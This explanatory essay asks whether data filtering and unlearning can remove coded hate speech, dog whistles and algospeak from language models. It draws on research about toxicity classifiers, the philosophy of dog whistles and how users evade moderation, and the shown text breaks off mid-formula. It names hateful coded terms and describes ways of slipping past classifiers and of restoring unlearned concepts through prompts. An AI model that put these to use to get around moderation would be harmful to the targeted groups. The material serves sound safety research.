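# Can removing harmful language from AI models keep up with coded and changing speech?

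## What the question is and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, which includes slurs, threats and a good deal of subtler contempt. A trained model can reproduce all of these. Developers have several ways to prevent this. Removal-based methods change the model, or the text used to train it, so that the model can no longer produce the harmful language or very rarely does. These methods require a description of what to remove. Hateful speech is hard to describe because much of it uses ordinary words and its vocabulary keeps changing.

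### How a language model works

Software cuts a text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each token into numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

The model processes its input through many layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the layers turn the input into increasingly abstract patterns, called internal representations, which emerge from training without anyone writing them by hand. A first, very large round of training (pre-training) gives the model its general command of language. Later rounds (post-training) shape how it behaves. A model is frozen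 between rounds, when its weights don't change.

Unlike a dictionary, a model has no separate entry for each word. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts models with databases, where someone can find a record and delete it. Nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information among a model's weights. A developer can instead train a new model without the offending data, at great expense, or adjust the existing weights and check what changed.

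### What a toxicity classifier does

Developers have far too much training data to read, so they often rely on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how hateful or abusive a text is. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Jigsaw will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

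Perspective API takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the classifier receives no information about who is speaking, to whom, or in what conversation, so the same sentence gets the same score in every context. It systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge. It has also flagged harmless text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity.

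These errors matter for removal because researchers have used Perspective both to filter the text that goes into language models and to evaluate what the models produce. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it for filtering and 61 for evaluation. If the same classifier is used for both, any hateful text that it scores too low stays in the training data and goes uncounted in the evaluation.

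### Removing, refusing and filtering

Suppose a user asks a model for a demeaning joke about a minority. A model trained to refuse declines, although its weights may still contain everything needed to write the joke. With an output filter, the model writes the joke and a separate program blocks it before the user sees it. Removal aims to produce a model that cannot write the joke, or almost never would. Developers can attempt this before training, by cutting harmful text from the data, or afterwards by unlearning, which is further training to make the model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data curation, training to refuse, unlearning and content filters as separate safeguards that developers may need to combine because each has gaps.

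Researchers disagree about what counts as removal. Bogen and colleagues reserve the word for training without the unwanted data, or for close approximations to that. They class most unlearning of generative models as "output suppression", because it makes the content less likely but guarantees nothing. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, instead classifies methods by intention. Removal-intended methods change the weights, whereas suppression-intended methods may also act on the input, the numbers passing between layers, or the output. In the broad sense, a removal-based method is any that changes weights or training data to make a model unable or unlikely to produce certain content. The narrower usage is still a useful warning that a model may stop producing an insult yet retain all it needs to produce it again.

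### Explicit and implicit harm

The distinctions are easier to see in an invented example. The Velmari are a small minority, many of whom used to work as tailors. One hostile neighbour writes that the Velmari are vermin and that someone should drive them out. Another remarks that it is funny how bicycles disappear whenever the Velmari come to market. Later, their enemies start calling them "thimbles", and one of them posts, "Three more thimbles moved into our street." Everyone else still uses the word to mean the sewing tool.

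The remark about vermin is explicit harm, harmful language that a reader can recognise from its words alone. Slurs and threats are also explicit harm. The remark about bicycles is implicit harm, because its words are ordinary but what it implies is harmful. The post about thimbles is implicit harm too, and it uses "thimble" as a coded term, an expression with an innocent meaning and a harmful one that only some of its audience know. Dog whistles are coded terms with one message for the public and another for an in-group. Algospeak is wording that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it clear to other people. The surface form of "thimble", its string of letters, is the same in the post as in a sewing manual.

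*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) compares the distinction between explicit and implicit abuse to the one linguists draw between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, its social associations. It also notes that users of some forums used "Skype" as a stand-in for a slur, so a word list that banned it would also have blocked ordinary mentions of the video-call service. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender, and contrasts it with explicit hate, which uses specific keywords. Indirect language can disparage people without using coded words. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging",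 in which no word has a second meaning.

Whether abuse counts as explicit or implicit also depends on what the reader already knows. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) classes a rude or insulting text about COVID-19 as explicit if someone could identify it as abusive without general knowledge of the pandemic. By that rule, 85% of the abusive texts in one dataset were explicit, compared with only 8% of those in a sample from another, though both shared the pandemic's vocabulary. A rule of this kind implies that a coded term can stop being implicit, because readers need much less background to spot the hostile use of "thimble" once they have all heard of it.

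The invented word follows a pattern that *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemy retention, in which an everyday word gains a derogatory sense and keeps its old one. "Snowflake" still means frozen water and is also a political insult. The paper's lexicon of 19 such English words lists 117 senses, 73 of them neutral. Deleting the words would therefore remove more harmless meanings than harmful ones, though this comparison counts dictionary senses, not how often each is used.

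### Saying what to remove

A removal target specifies what a removal method should delete. It may be a collection of example texts, a classifier's score, or a direction inside the model, which is a pattern in the model's internal representations associated with the unwanted content. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that researchers sometimes define the target as particular pieces of data and sometimes as a broader concept.

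When the target consists of examples, the texts the model should unlearn form the forget set. The retain set holds texts on which the model's behaviour must stay unchanged. For the Velmari, a forget set might contain several hundred hostile posts about thimbles, and a retain set might contain sewing instructions and ordinary news about Velmari people. In the original privacy setting, the forget set was a part of the training data that someone wanted withdrawn. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) note in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning for content regulation is looser, because the developer wants certain knowledge gone regardless of which training texts supplied it.

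That looseness makes the boundary hard to draw. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a developer wants an image model to stop producing Spider-Man. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would work, but it would also make the model useless for much else. Removing "thimble" raises the same problem. If a developer deletes only the posts that contain the word, the remark about bicycles remains. Deleting everything that connects the Velmari with crime, housing or tailoring would also remove their history and the reporting on their mistreatment. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work often lacks a clear boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep.

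### Three routes into a model's output

A model's hostile use of "thimble" can come from its training, from the prompt, or from the model coining that use itself. Lexical drift is the change over time in which words exist, what they mean and how offensive they are. It affects each of these routes differently.

On the training route, the model learned the usage from hostile posts in its training data. Removal fits this case best, because the weights contain something to remove. However, a model cannot have memorised a term coined after its training ended. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected and dated 4,271 new Korean expressions, then tested 21 models on expressions from before and after each model's training cutoff. Given the word alone, the proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of the older items on average and 11.1% of the newer ones. The second figure is not zero, probably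 because the meaning of some compounds is clear from their parts and because a word may circulate for a while before its first dated record. Models also learn little about words that appear just before the cutoff. Five models that the researchers tracked year by year could define only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. A developer may therefore find little to remove for a new slur today, but much more after the next round of training.

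Through the prompt route, a model can use a term it has no memory of. The term appears in the user's message, or in a document or web page that the system retrieves, and the model infers from the surrounding text how to use it. One example sentence raised the proprietary models' score on post-cutoff words from 11.1% to 31.2%. The models succeeded 83.3% of the time when they only had to fill a gap with one of four words. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a prompt can undo even a perfect removal. In their example, a model that has lost the concept of a tiger can recover it from a description, because it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras.

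Kim and colleagues tested only new word forms, whereas a thimble is an old word with a new sense, and the old sense might interfere with the new one. When the models had to work out how a word was formed, giving them the correct definition improved their answers by 10.8 percentage points for post-cutoff words but only 3.3 for older ones. This suggests that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to change. It is only a hint, though, because the task tested word formation rather than meaning.

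On the coinage route, the model makes up the term. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared slang produced by GPT-4o and Llama-3 with a dictionary of human slang. Both models could invent words and give existing words new meanings. When free to choose, they strongly favoured inventing words, whereas the human entries were more evenly split. Models seldom coin words without encouragement, though. Kim and colleagues had groups of four AI agents talk to one another, and a shared new name emerged in 8–24% of sessions. The share rose to 88–94% when the agents were given a realistic social setting and a neutral reminder of how words can be formed. Neither experiment measured how often models coin terms of abuse, and the machine-made slang in Wu and Sun's collection tended to be about cheerful subjects, so the danger on this route is possible but its size is unknown. It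 still complicates removal, because a forget set cannot list a word that does not exist yet.

### Three tests of keeping up

A removal method can keep up in one respect and fall behind in another, so the question needs three separate tests.

The test of coverage concerns implicit harm that exists now. It checks whether the treated model has stopped producing the remark about bicycles as well as the remark about vermin. Scoring this is difficult because people often label the same text differently. When ElSherief and colleagues had three people label each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, all three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets. At least two agreed on 95.3%, so the labels are usable, but a method's score will partly depend on whose judgement the researchers took as correct.

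Transfer is whether removal also affects wordings outside the removal target. If the forget set contains only posts with "thimble", the test is whether the model still makes the same insult with another tailoring word, or with no special word at all. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say an evaluation of unlearning should check, among other things, whether the effect extends to other ways of expressing what is in the forget set. They pair this with locality, the requirement that harmless abilities stay intact. In this example, the model must still be able to handle "thimble" in a sewing manual.

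Speed means how fast a model is updated relative to how fast the language changes. To remove a new term, somebody has to notice it, collect examples, retrain the model and check for damage. If this takes six months and the term's users move on after four, the update arrives too late for that term, though it may still help with texts that keep the old word in circulation. The tools developers use also become outdated. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10–15% of their accuracy score on text from well outside their training period. Retraining the classifier, however, changes the measure. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, and the number it labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the prompts were the same.

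## How one expression can carry two meanings

Two audiences can read the same post about thimbles and take different meanings from it. Linguists and philosophers of language have tried to explain how this is possible, mostly by studying political speech. They disagree about whether the harm lies in the word's meaning, the listener's inference or the speaker's intention. A developer who wants to remove the harm from a model would have to target something different in each case.

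### How a dog whistle works

Computational researchers usually start from the linguists Henderson and McCready's account in *How dogwhistles work* (2018). *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the account with "cosmopolitan", which the US senator Josh Hawley used repeatedly in a 2019 speech attacking a "cosmopolitan elite".

The speaker sends both a message and a persona, the social identity the speaker presents. Listeners in the out-group, meaning the general public, recover only the message, so they take "cosmopolitan" literally and hear a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people. Listeners in the in-group also recognise the persona, because they know who tends to talk this way, so they read "cosmopolitan" as "Jewish". If anyone objects, the speaker can insist on the literal meaning. The words alone cannot settle what a particular speaker,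 including Hawley, intended.

McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, describes the listener's part with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(persona | message) ∝ P(persona) × P(message | persona)

The left side is the probability a listener assigns to a persona after hearing the message. It is proportional to the probability they assigned beforehand, multiplied by how likely they think a speaker with that persona would be to choose those words. Suppose two people read the thimble post, and both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that its writer hates the Velmari. One thinks people who hate the Velmari are twenty times as likely as others to write about thimbles like this, so raises the estimate to about 69%. The other has never noticed any connection and stays at 10%.

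McCready's speaker chooses words by adding up how all the listeners will react to the personas they infer. If the first reader likes haters of the Velmari exactly as much as the second dislikes them, an open slur gains the writer nothing, because both readers become certain and their reactions cancel out. The coded post wins most of the first reader's approval and costs little with the second. (McCready's full formula also counts how much the speaker wants to project each persona.)

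On this account, the harm depends on a learned link between an expression and the people who use it. A language model can learn such links from text because hostile posts share a vocabulary. A removal method would have to break the link, but doing so might also stop the model from recognising the insult when someone else writes it.

### Signalling an identity and changing the message

Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. The first only signals who the speaker is. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the American people, a phrase from a Christian hymn. McCready thinks the phrase probably added nothing to what Bush said about the power and only marked him as an evangelical. Similarly, the Green Party politician Jill Stein said in 2016 that she thought vaccines worked, but people accused her of opposing them because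 she had used the phrase "big pharma", which is common among vaccine opponents.

The second type also changes the message for those who recognise it. When the congressman Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 about men not working "in our inner cities", everyone heard a reference to a place, and some heard a reference to Black neighbourhoods. In McCready's model, the listener first works out the speaker's persona, then uses it to work out what the speaker is saying. "Cosmopolitan" and "thimble" belong to this type.

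The boundary between dog whistles that carry a coded message and those that only signal identity is blurred in practice. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, offers two readings of Bush's phrase: it may mean "the power of Christ", or it may only show that Bush speaks like a fundamentalist. When Saul presented the paper in the United States, some Christians thought the first reading was exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical. Even in-group members can disagree about what a dog whistle means, which makes examples harder to label. Dog whistles that only signal identity are also harder to remove, because the sentence may contain no hostile claim, even for people who recognise the signal.

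### Harm in the word, the inference or the intention

In 2015 the philosopher Jason Stanley argued that the harm lies in the word itself. On his view, when news media keep pairing "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the word comes to convey that Black people are lazy. It conveys this without stating it, just as "John stopped smoking" implies that John used to smoke. If Stanley is right, every use of the word does some damage, and a developer has a reason to delete it.

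In *Code words in political discourse*, Khoo (2017) argues that "inner city" does not carry a racial background meaning. Speakers cannot take back a background meaning without contradicting themselves, as in "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all." But "Food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white" is coherent, whether or not it is true. Khoo also denies that "inner city" is ambiguous. "Funny" is ambiguous, so a funny man may be strange rather than humorous, but a pastor who lives and works only in the suburbs is not an inner city pastor in any sense. McCready adds that people can know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations, whereas nobody fully understands a slur without knowing that it is derogatory.

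These tests make a strong case against Stanley's view of such phrases. Saul also gives a counterexample in which a Black speaker tells a left-wing Black audience that his mother relied on welfare while earning the engineering degree that got the family out of poverty. The story demeans no one, but a method that deleted the word "welfare" would remove it too.

Khoo argues that the harm comes from what listeners infer, and that code words "are not code for anything". If a politician says that a programme will benefit inner city families, listeners who already believe that the inner city is mostly home to poor Black people may conclude that the programme will mostly benefit poor Black people. They can oppose it for that reason and still say, even to themselves, that their objection is about spending. The politician need not have intended any of this.

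His main evidence is an experiment that White published in 2007. Participants read a news story in which a congressman defended food stamps as helping African American, inner city, poor or just American families, depending on the version. Racial prejudice among white participants became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition only in the "inner city" version, where the most prejudiced participants were less than half as supportive as the least prejudiced. Naming African Americans did not have this effect, which fits the idea that deniability matters.

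If Khoo is right, a harmful sentence may contain no harmful wording to delete, because the stereotype is in the reader's mind, and changing a model's weights cannot remove it from there. A developer could try to remove the model's own version of the stereotype so that the model stops writing passages that rely on it. But beliefs about who lives in inner cities overlap with facts about housing and segregation that a useful model should know.

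Synonyms create a problem for Khoo. If the effect of "inner city" comes entirely from beliefs about the place, any phrase for the same place should have the same effect, and McCready points out that "downtown neighborhoods" does not. Khoo replies that people can hold different beliefs about one thing depending on how they think of it. Someone might picture Black residents when thinking of "the inner city" but not when thinking of "densely populated urban areas". This is plausible, but Khoo thereby concedes that the wording matters. Khoo also accepts that the phrase might work by association rather than inference, and proposes testing whether people react when a speaker mentions "inner city" only to criticise its use. For removal, the question is whether deleting one phrase would weaken the effect or any paraphrase would restore it.

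Saul instead divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones. Overt dog whistles carry a coded message that the in-group consciously recognises. When Bush declared opposition to *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans, anti-abortion voters heard a promise about abortion, because their movement often compares the two issues. Covert dog whistles affect people who do not notice them, by making their existing attitudes influence their view of a question that those attitudes would otherwise not have affected.

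The evidence for covert dog whistles includes a 2005 experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley, who asked people whether to spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. Racial attitudes predicted the answers only when the question described the criminals as "inner city". With that phrase, racial conservatives favoured prisons more and racial liberals favoured them less, which is hard to explain if the phrase simply carries an insult. Saul also discusses a 1988 campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed rape and assault while on leave from prison. The advertisement showed Horton's picture but never mentioned race. As people saw more of it, racially resentful voters became more likely to favour the elder George Bush, but this relationship began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist.

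Saul concludes that a deliberate covert dog whistle is defined by its intended effect, which fails if the audience recognises the intention. But the harm can occur without the intention. Reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning spread its effect unintentionally. A language model that reproduces a phrase from its training data can spread the phrase's effect in a similar way, whether or not models have intentions. A removal method cannot select texts by intention, because a strategist and an unwitting reporter may write the same sentence. It would have to select them by their likely effect, which varies with the reader.

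One explanation Saul offers for the *Dred Scott* case is that listeners notice the remark is irrelevant and search for a hidden point. McCready objects that the people most likely to find it irrelevant are those who don't know the code, while anti-abortion voters see its relevance at once. The objection is good, but it doesn't affect Saul's account of covert dog whistles, which nobody needs to decode.

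No single account fits every coded term. Khoo's account works well for "inner city", where a stereotype connects the phrase to the group. It works less well for "Skype" as a stand-in for a slur, because no belief about video calls leads a listener to the people it insults. Khoo allows that listeners may have beliefs about a word rather than a thing, but knowing that certain people use "Skype" for a group is hard to distinguish from knowing a second meaning. The removal target for such arbitrary labels is one sense of one word, while for stereotypes it is a pattern of inference that many wordings can trigger.

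### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Philosophers tend to reuse the same few examples of dog whistles, but Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English ones from academic work, journalism, blogs and community wikis, along with more than 1,000 surface forms (variants and closely related terms). They labelled each entry by persona, type and register. Of the 340, 193 are formal or originated offline, and 147 are informal or originated online. Each entry has an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example, including who used it and when.

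Their taxonomy extends Henderson and McCready's two types. The expressions in the first row below only signal a persona, while those in the other two rows also change the message.

| What the expression does | Entries | Kinds | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Signals a persona only | 87 | Symbols (35), terms members use for themselves (32), references to shared culture (18), in-group labels (2) | Triple parentheses, an antisemitic symbol |
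| Names a concept | 118 | Policies (41), values (37), jokes and mockery (11), other concepts (29) | "Law and order" |
| Refers to a target group | 135 | Stereotype-based labels (64), stereotype-based descriptions (34), arbitrary labels (23), people or institutions that represent the group (10), sound-alikes (4) | "Cosmopolitan", "inner city" |

Only the code words in the last row, 40% of the entries, stand in for the name of a group. A developer could not find the rest by looking for words that behave like group names. Arbitrary labels and sound-alikes, for which a single sense of a word is the most reasonable target for removal, account for only 8% of the entries.

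These proportions describe only the dog whistles that outsiders have found. Mendelsohn and colleagues do not belong to most of the groups they studied, and members have little reason to help, since exposure makes a dog whistle less useful. The glossary is mostly American, and some entries depend on contested judgements. For instance, it labels "sex-based rights" transphobic based on an explanation in a Medium post, and many people who use the phrase would reject that label. Some dog whistles, such as Bush's appeal to evangelicals, are not hateful. A removal method that targeted the whole glossary would therefore delete some political and religious speech that is not abusive.

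### Euphemism, algospeak and polite stereotypes

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) defines euphemisms as substitutes that make a more offensive term sound less unpleasant. Everyone at a funeral knows what "passed away" means, so the phrase softens the message without hiding it. "Inner city" can be a euphemism when all listeners recognise the reference to race, and a dog whistle when only some do.

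Algospeak hides a message from machines, whereas a dog whistle hides it from people and so would be useful even at a public meeting where no software is involved. The two overlap online, where dog whistles also get past toxicity classifiers, as Mendelsohn and colleagues confirmed with Perspective. "Skype", used in place of a slur, is one of a set of substitutions that white supremacists invented on the forum 4chan. People adopted such terms largely to evade moderation, but the terms also confuse readers who have not learned them.

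Readers can work out the implied meaning of a politely worded stereotype, such as the remark about the Velmari and bicycles, just by asking why anyone would mention the two together. This requires no coded term or in-group.

Research on detoxified models often uses two datasets of implicit harm, and neither is a collection of dog whistles. ElSherief and colleagues released the first, the Implicit Hate Corpus, with *Latent Hatred*. It contains 22,056 tweets from prominent American extremist groups, including 6,346 that express implicit hate. Annotators sorted these into six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. They also wrote out what the tweets imply. These explanations are helpful for studying removal because they record the harmful content separately from its wording. The corpus covers both coded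 and indirect language, so an overall score does not show which of the two a model handles badly.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the second dataset, *ToxiGen*, by having the language model GPT-3 write about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They gave GPT-3 examples to imitate, and for some of the statements they used a toxicity classifier to steer it towards sentences that the classifier would misjudge. Almost none of the statements contain slurs or swearing. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech. The harmless statements can be used to test whether a treated model has become unable to discuss a group at all. But ToxiGen mostly tests stereotypes about groups that the text identifies, so a good result on it is little evidence of how a model handles "thimble". Its sentences may also be more uniform than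 what people post, because a machine wrote them all.

### Where a list of banned strings still works

A list of banned strings matches text regardless of its meaning, so it works best when nearly every use of a string is harmful. This is true of some slurs and of coined insults such as "cuckservative", which has no everyday meaning to protect. Developers can filter text containing these words from training data or use it to build a forget set with fairly little collateral damage, although this would also catch quotations, news reports and research.

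Most coded terms also have innocent uses. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that for most terms in their glossary, the innocent uses may outnumber the coded ones, and give "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as examples. Some terms, such as the Yiddish word "goy", come from the group that others now use them against. Saul's *Dogwhistles and figleaves* discusses "88", which Nazis use online to mean "Heil Hitler". A filter for "88" would also remove text that uses the number for a birth year, a price or the keys on a piano.

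In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit posts and US congressional records for the glossary's surface forms and found about 7.1 million passages. The search could not separate coded uses from innocent ones, so they gave a language model the coded meaning of each term and asked it to pick out the sentences that used it. This produced a dataset of 16,550 coded examples. The two numbers don't give a rate of coded use, because the researchers kept only examples on which the model's answers were consistent. But a list is still useful for narrowing down a huge body of text before a person or a model reads each passage in context.

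Somebody also has to maintain the list. Sasse and colleagues note that such lists are laborious to compile by hand and cannot adapt by themselves. In their hypothetical example, speakers replace "cosmopolitan" with "cosmos", and a system that covers both senses of "cosmopolitan" still misses the new word. Adding "cosmos" to the list would catch it but would also flag text about astronomy.

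## How people alter words to avoid moderation, and what limits them

A list of banned strings misses "cosmos" until somebody adds it. A toxicity classifier might do better because it scores the whole sentence, including the words that weren't altered. Researchers have tested this on commercial classifiers, and others have observed what people do when a platform restricts certain words. Their findings matter for removing harmful language from AI models because developers filter training data with the same kind of classifier, and because altered posts can end up in that data.

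### Dog whistles and toxicity scores

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective with 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. They filled the gap for a group's name in each template with ordinary group labels, slurs or dog whistles. They used racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms because these are the most common in their glossary. Perspective then scored the resulting 7,665 sentences for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

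For each of the three prejudices, sentences with dog whistles had lower average scores on all three measures than sentences with group labels or slurs. The sentence templates were the same throughout, so the difference came from the expressions inserted into them.

More surprisingly, sentences with slurs scored as less toxic on average than sentences with plain group labels, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The N-word almost always raised the score above that of "Black" or "Black people", but some other highly derogatory words lowered it. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised those words as names for a group. If so, a classifier can miss explicit slurs for the same reason it misses dog whistles.

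The test is a little unfair because Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Someone who doesn't know the code would probably also find a hostile sentence about "bankers" milder than the same sentence about Jews. A low score may therefore correctly predict what most readers would think but be useless to a developer who wants to filter out antisemitism. The averages also don't show how many sentences would pass a platform's cut-off.

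Only existing users can still repeat the test before Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Other moderation services have the same problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. All five missed too much implicit hate, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to detect hate speech. They also flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too many replies that argued against hate. A classifier that depends on group names will make both kinds of error, because coded posts leave the names out and replies defending a group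 usually include them.

### Instagram's hashtags and Twitter's code words

Two older cases show how users responded to moderation. Both are now history, since the platforms and their software have changed a great deal.

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that were popular in communities that treat eating disorders as a reasonable way to live. People could still post the banned tags, but searches no longer found them. Stevie Chancellor and other researchers at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from these communities from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), users largely replaced the banned tags with respelled versions. They turned the 17 moderated terms into hundreds of variants, an average of about 40 per term and 107 for one of them. Posts with the variants received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals,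 and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community did.

According to Georgia Tech's headline, the ban also made things worse, but that is harder to establish. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed members, who would have liked and commented more anyway. The evidence that users replaced the banned strings with similar ones is much stronger.

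Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed up in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* by analyzing more than two million Instagram posts, and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They treat distinctive spelling as a way for a community to build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. That gives members a reason to keep a respelling even when it no longer gets past any filter.

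On Twitter, people replaced whole words instead. "Skype" and the other code words from 4chan, mostly names of companies and products, appeared on Twitter in the autumn of 2016. For *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017), Magu, Joshi and Luo collected over a million tweets containing the known code words and labelled 1,999 of them. They counted a tweet as hateful only if it used a code word to attack a group, so they labelled a tweet benign if it used the code to warn off a racist.

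They then trained a simple classifier on the words in each tweet, ignoring their order. Since every tweet had a code word in it, the classifier had to use the other words. Far-right hashtags and words such as "war" and "destroy" were among the best clues. The classifier labelled 79.4% of the tweets correctly, missing 17% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 25% of the benign ones.

This was a good result for such a crude method, but Magu and colleagues had chosen roughly equal numbers of hateful and benign tweets. Suppose that only 1 in 100 tweets mentioning Skype were hateful. Among 10,000 such tweets, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 hateful ones and flag about 2,460 of the 9,900 benign ones. About 97% of the tweets it flagged would be benign, so a developer who used it to collect a forget set would gather mostly ordinary tweets about Skype.

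Magu and colleagues later checked for new code words and found none, which they took as a sign that such vocabulary changes slowly. They don't say how long they waited, so this is weak evidence. Still, the contrast with Instagram makes sense. People can respell a word on their own because readers can recognize the original, but a newcomer can't tell whom "Skype" refers to unless somebody explains it.

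### Altered words in ordinary videos

Much algospeak is unrelated to hate. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used it to get around moderation they considered unjust. One of their examples is "le$bean" for "lesbian", a word that no fair rule would ban. Mendelsohn and colleagues also note that people use coded language to escape censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups may use it for safety.

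*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) has the largest count. It examined 200,913 Chinese-language videos from 96 YouTube channels, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. Most of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and have larger audiences there. The creators often alter only the captions and not the spoken words. Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software.

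Zhao counted one type of alteration, in which a creator replaces Chinese characters with Latin letters that indicate their pronunciation. A version of GPT-4o proposed altered terms and their likely originals, and Zhao checked every entry by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one of these terms. These are minimum figures because Zhao did not count emojis, omitted words or substitute expressions.

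Creators altered words about killing most often, but only in 5.5% of uses. They altered words about poison and drugs in 4.3% of uses, words about weapons in 3.5%, and superlatives such as "first" and "most" in 1.8%. Superlatives are harmless, but Chinese advertising law forbids merchants to make absolute claims, and creators seem to have applied the rule to film summaries. Zhao found few altered political terms and suspects that creators avoid the most dangerous subjects entirely.

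Creators were often guessing at what moderation would punish. Zhao ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that warn creators about sensitive vocabulary. Of the 171 words creators had altered, the tools together flagged only 61. Most of the words the tools flagged were ones creators had left unaltered. A Douyin vice-president had also publicly called it a rumour that people must avoid the ordinary word for money. Zhao concludes that creators respond to what they believe about moderation, whatever the platform really does. If so, a platform can't stop people from altering words just by relaxing its rules, and developers will keep finding altered words in ordinary text.

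Algospeak is therefore a poor sign that a text is harmful. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined potentially harmful videos of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, another video platform, and found coded terms in the titles, captions, on-screen text or transcripts of at least 11% of them. That figure isn't comparable with Zhao's 15%, because the two studies counted different kinds of alteration. But it suggests that a search for coded terms would miss many harmful videos, while Zhao's results suggest that a search for altered spellings would bring in a great many harmless ones.

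How well a code works also depends on who is reading. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) scored 721,236 Reddit posts about climate change for how well they concealed something toxic, and examined the 13,780 that scored highest, about 2% of the total. Readers in general could recognise contempt hidden behind a euphemistic label, but only experts could recognise it behind misused scientific jargon. The experts' ability to see through the jargon was associated with a 16.5% reduction in assessed harm. A language model assessed the harm, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of experts (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Climate arguments are very different from ethnic hatred, but the result shows that a message can be obvious to one group of people and opaque to another even before any software is involved.

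### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

Someone who alters a message to fool a machine risks confusing people too. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model this risk mathematically in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They start from the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of conversation as a joint activity, in which people rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Clark distinguishes the people a speaker addresses from bystanders who overhear, and in algospeak the bystander is the moderation software.

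The model has two curves. One gives the share of readers who understand a message after a certain amount of alteration, *d*:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

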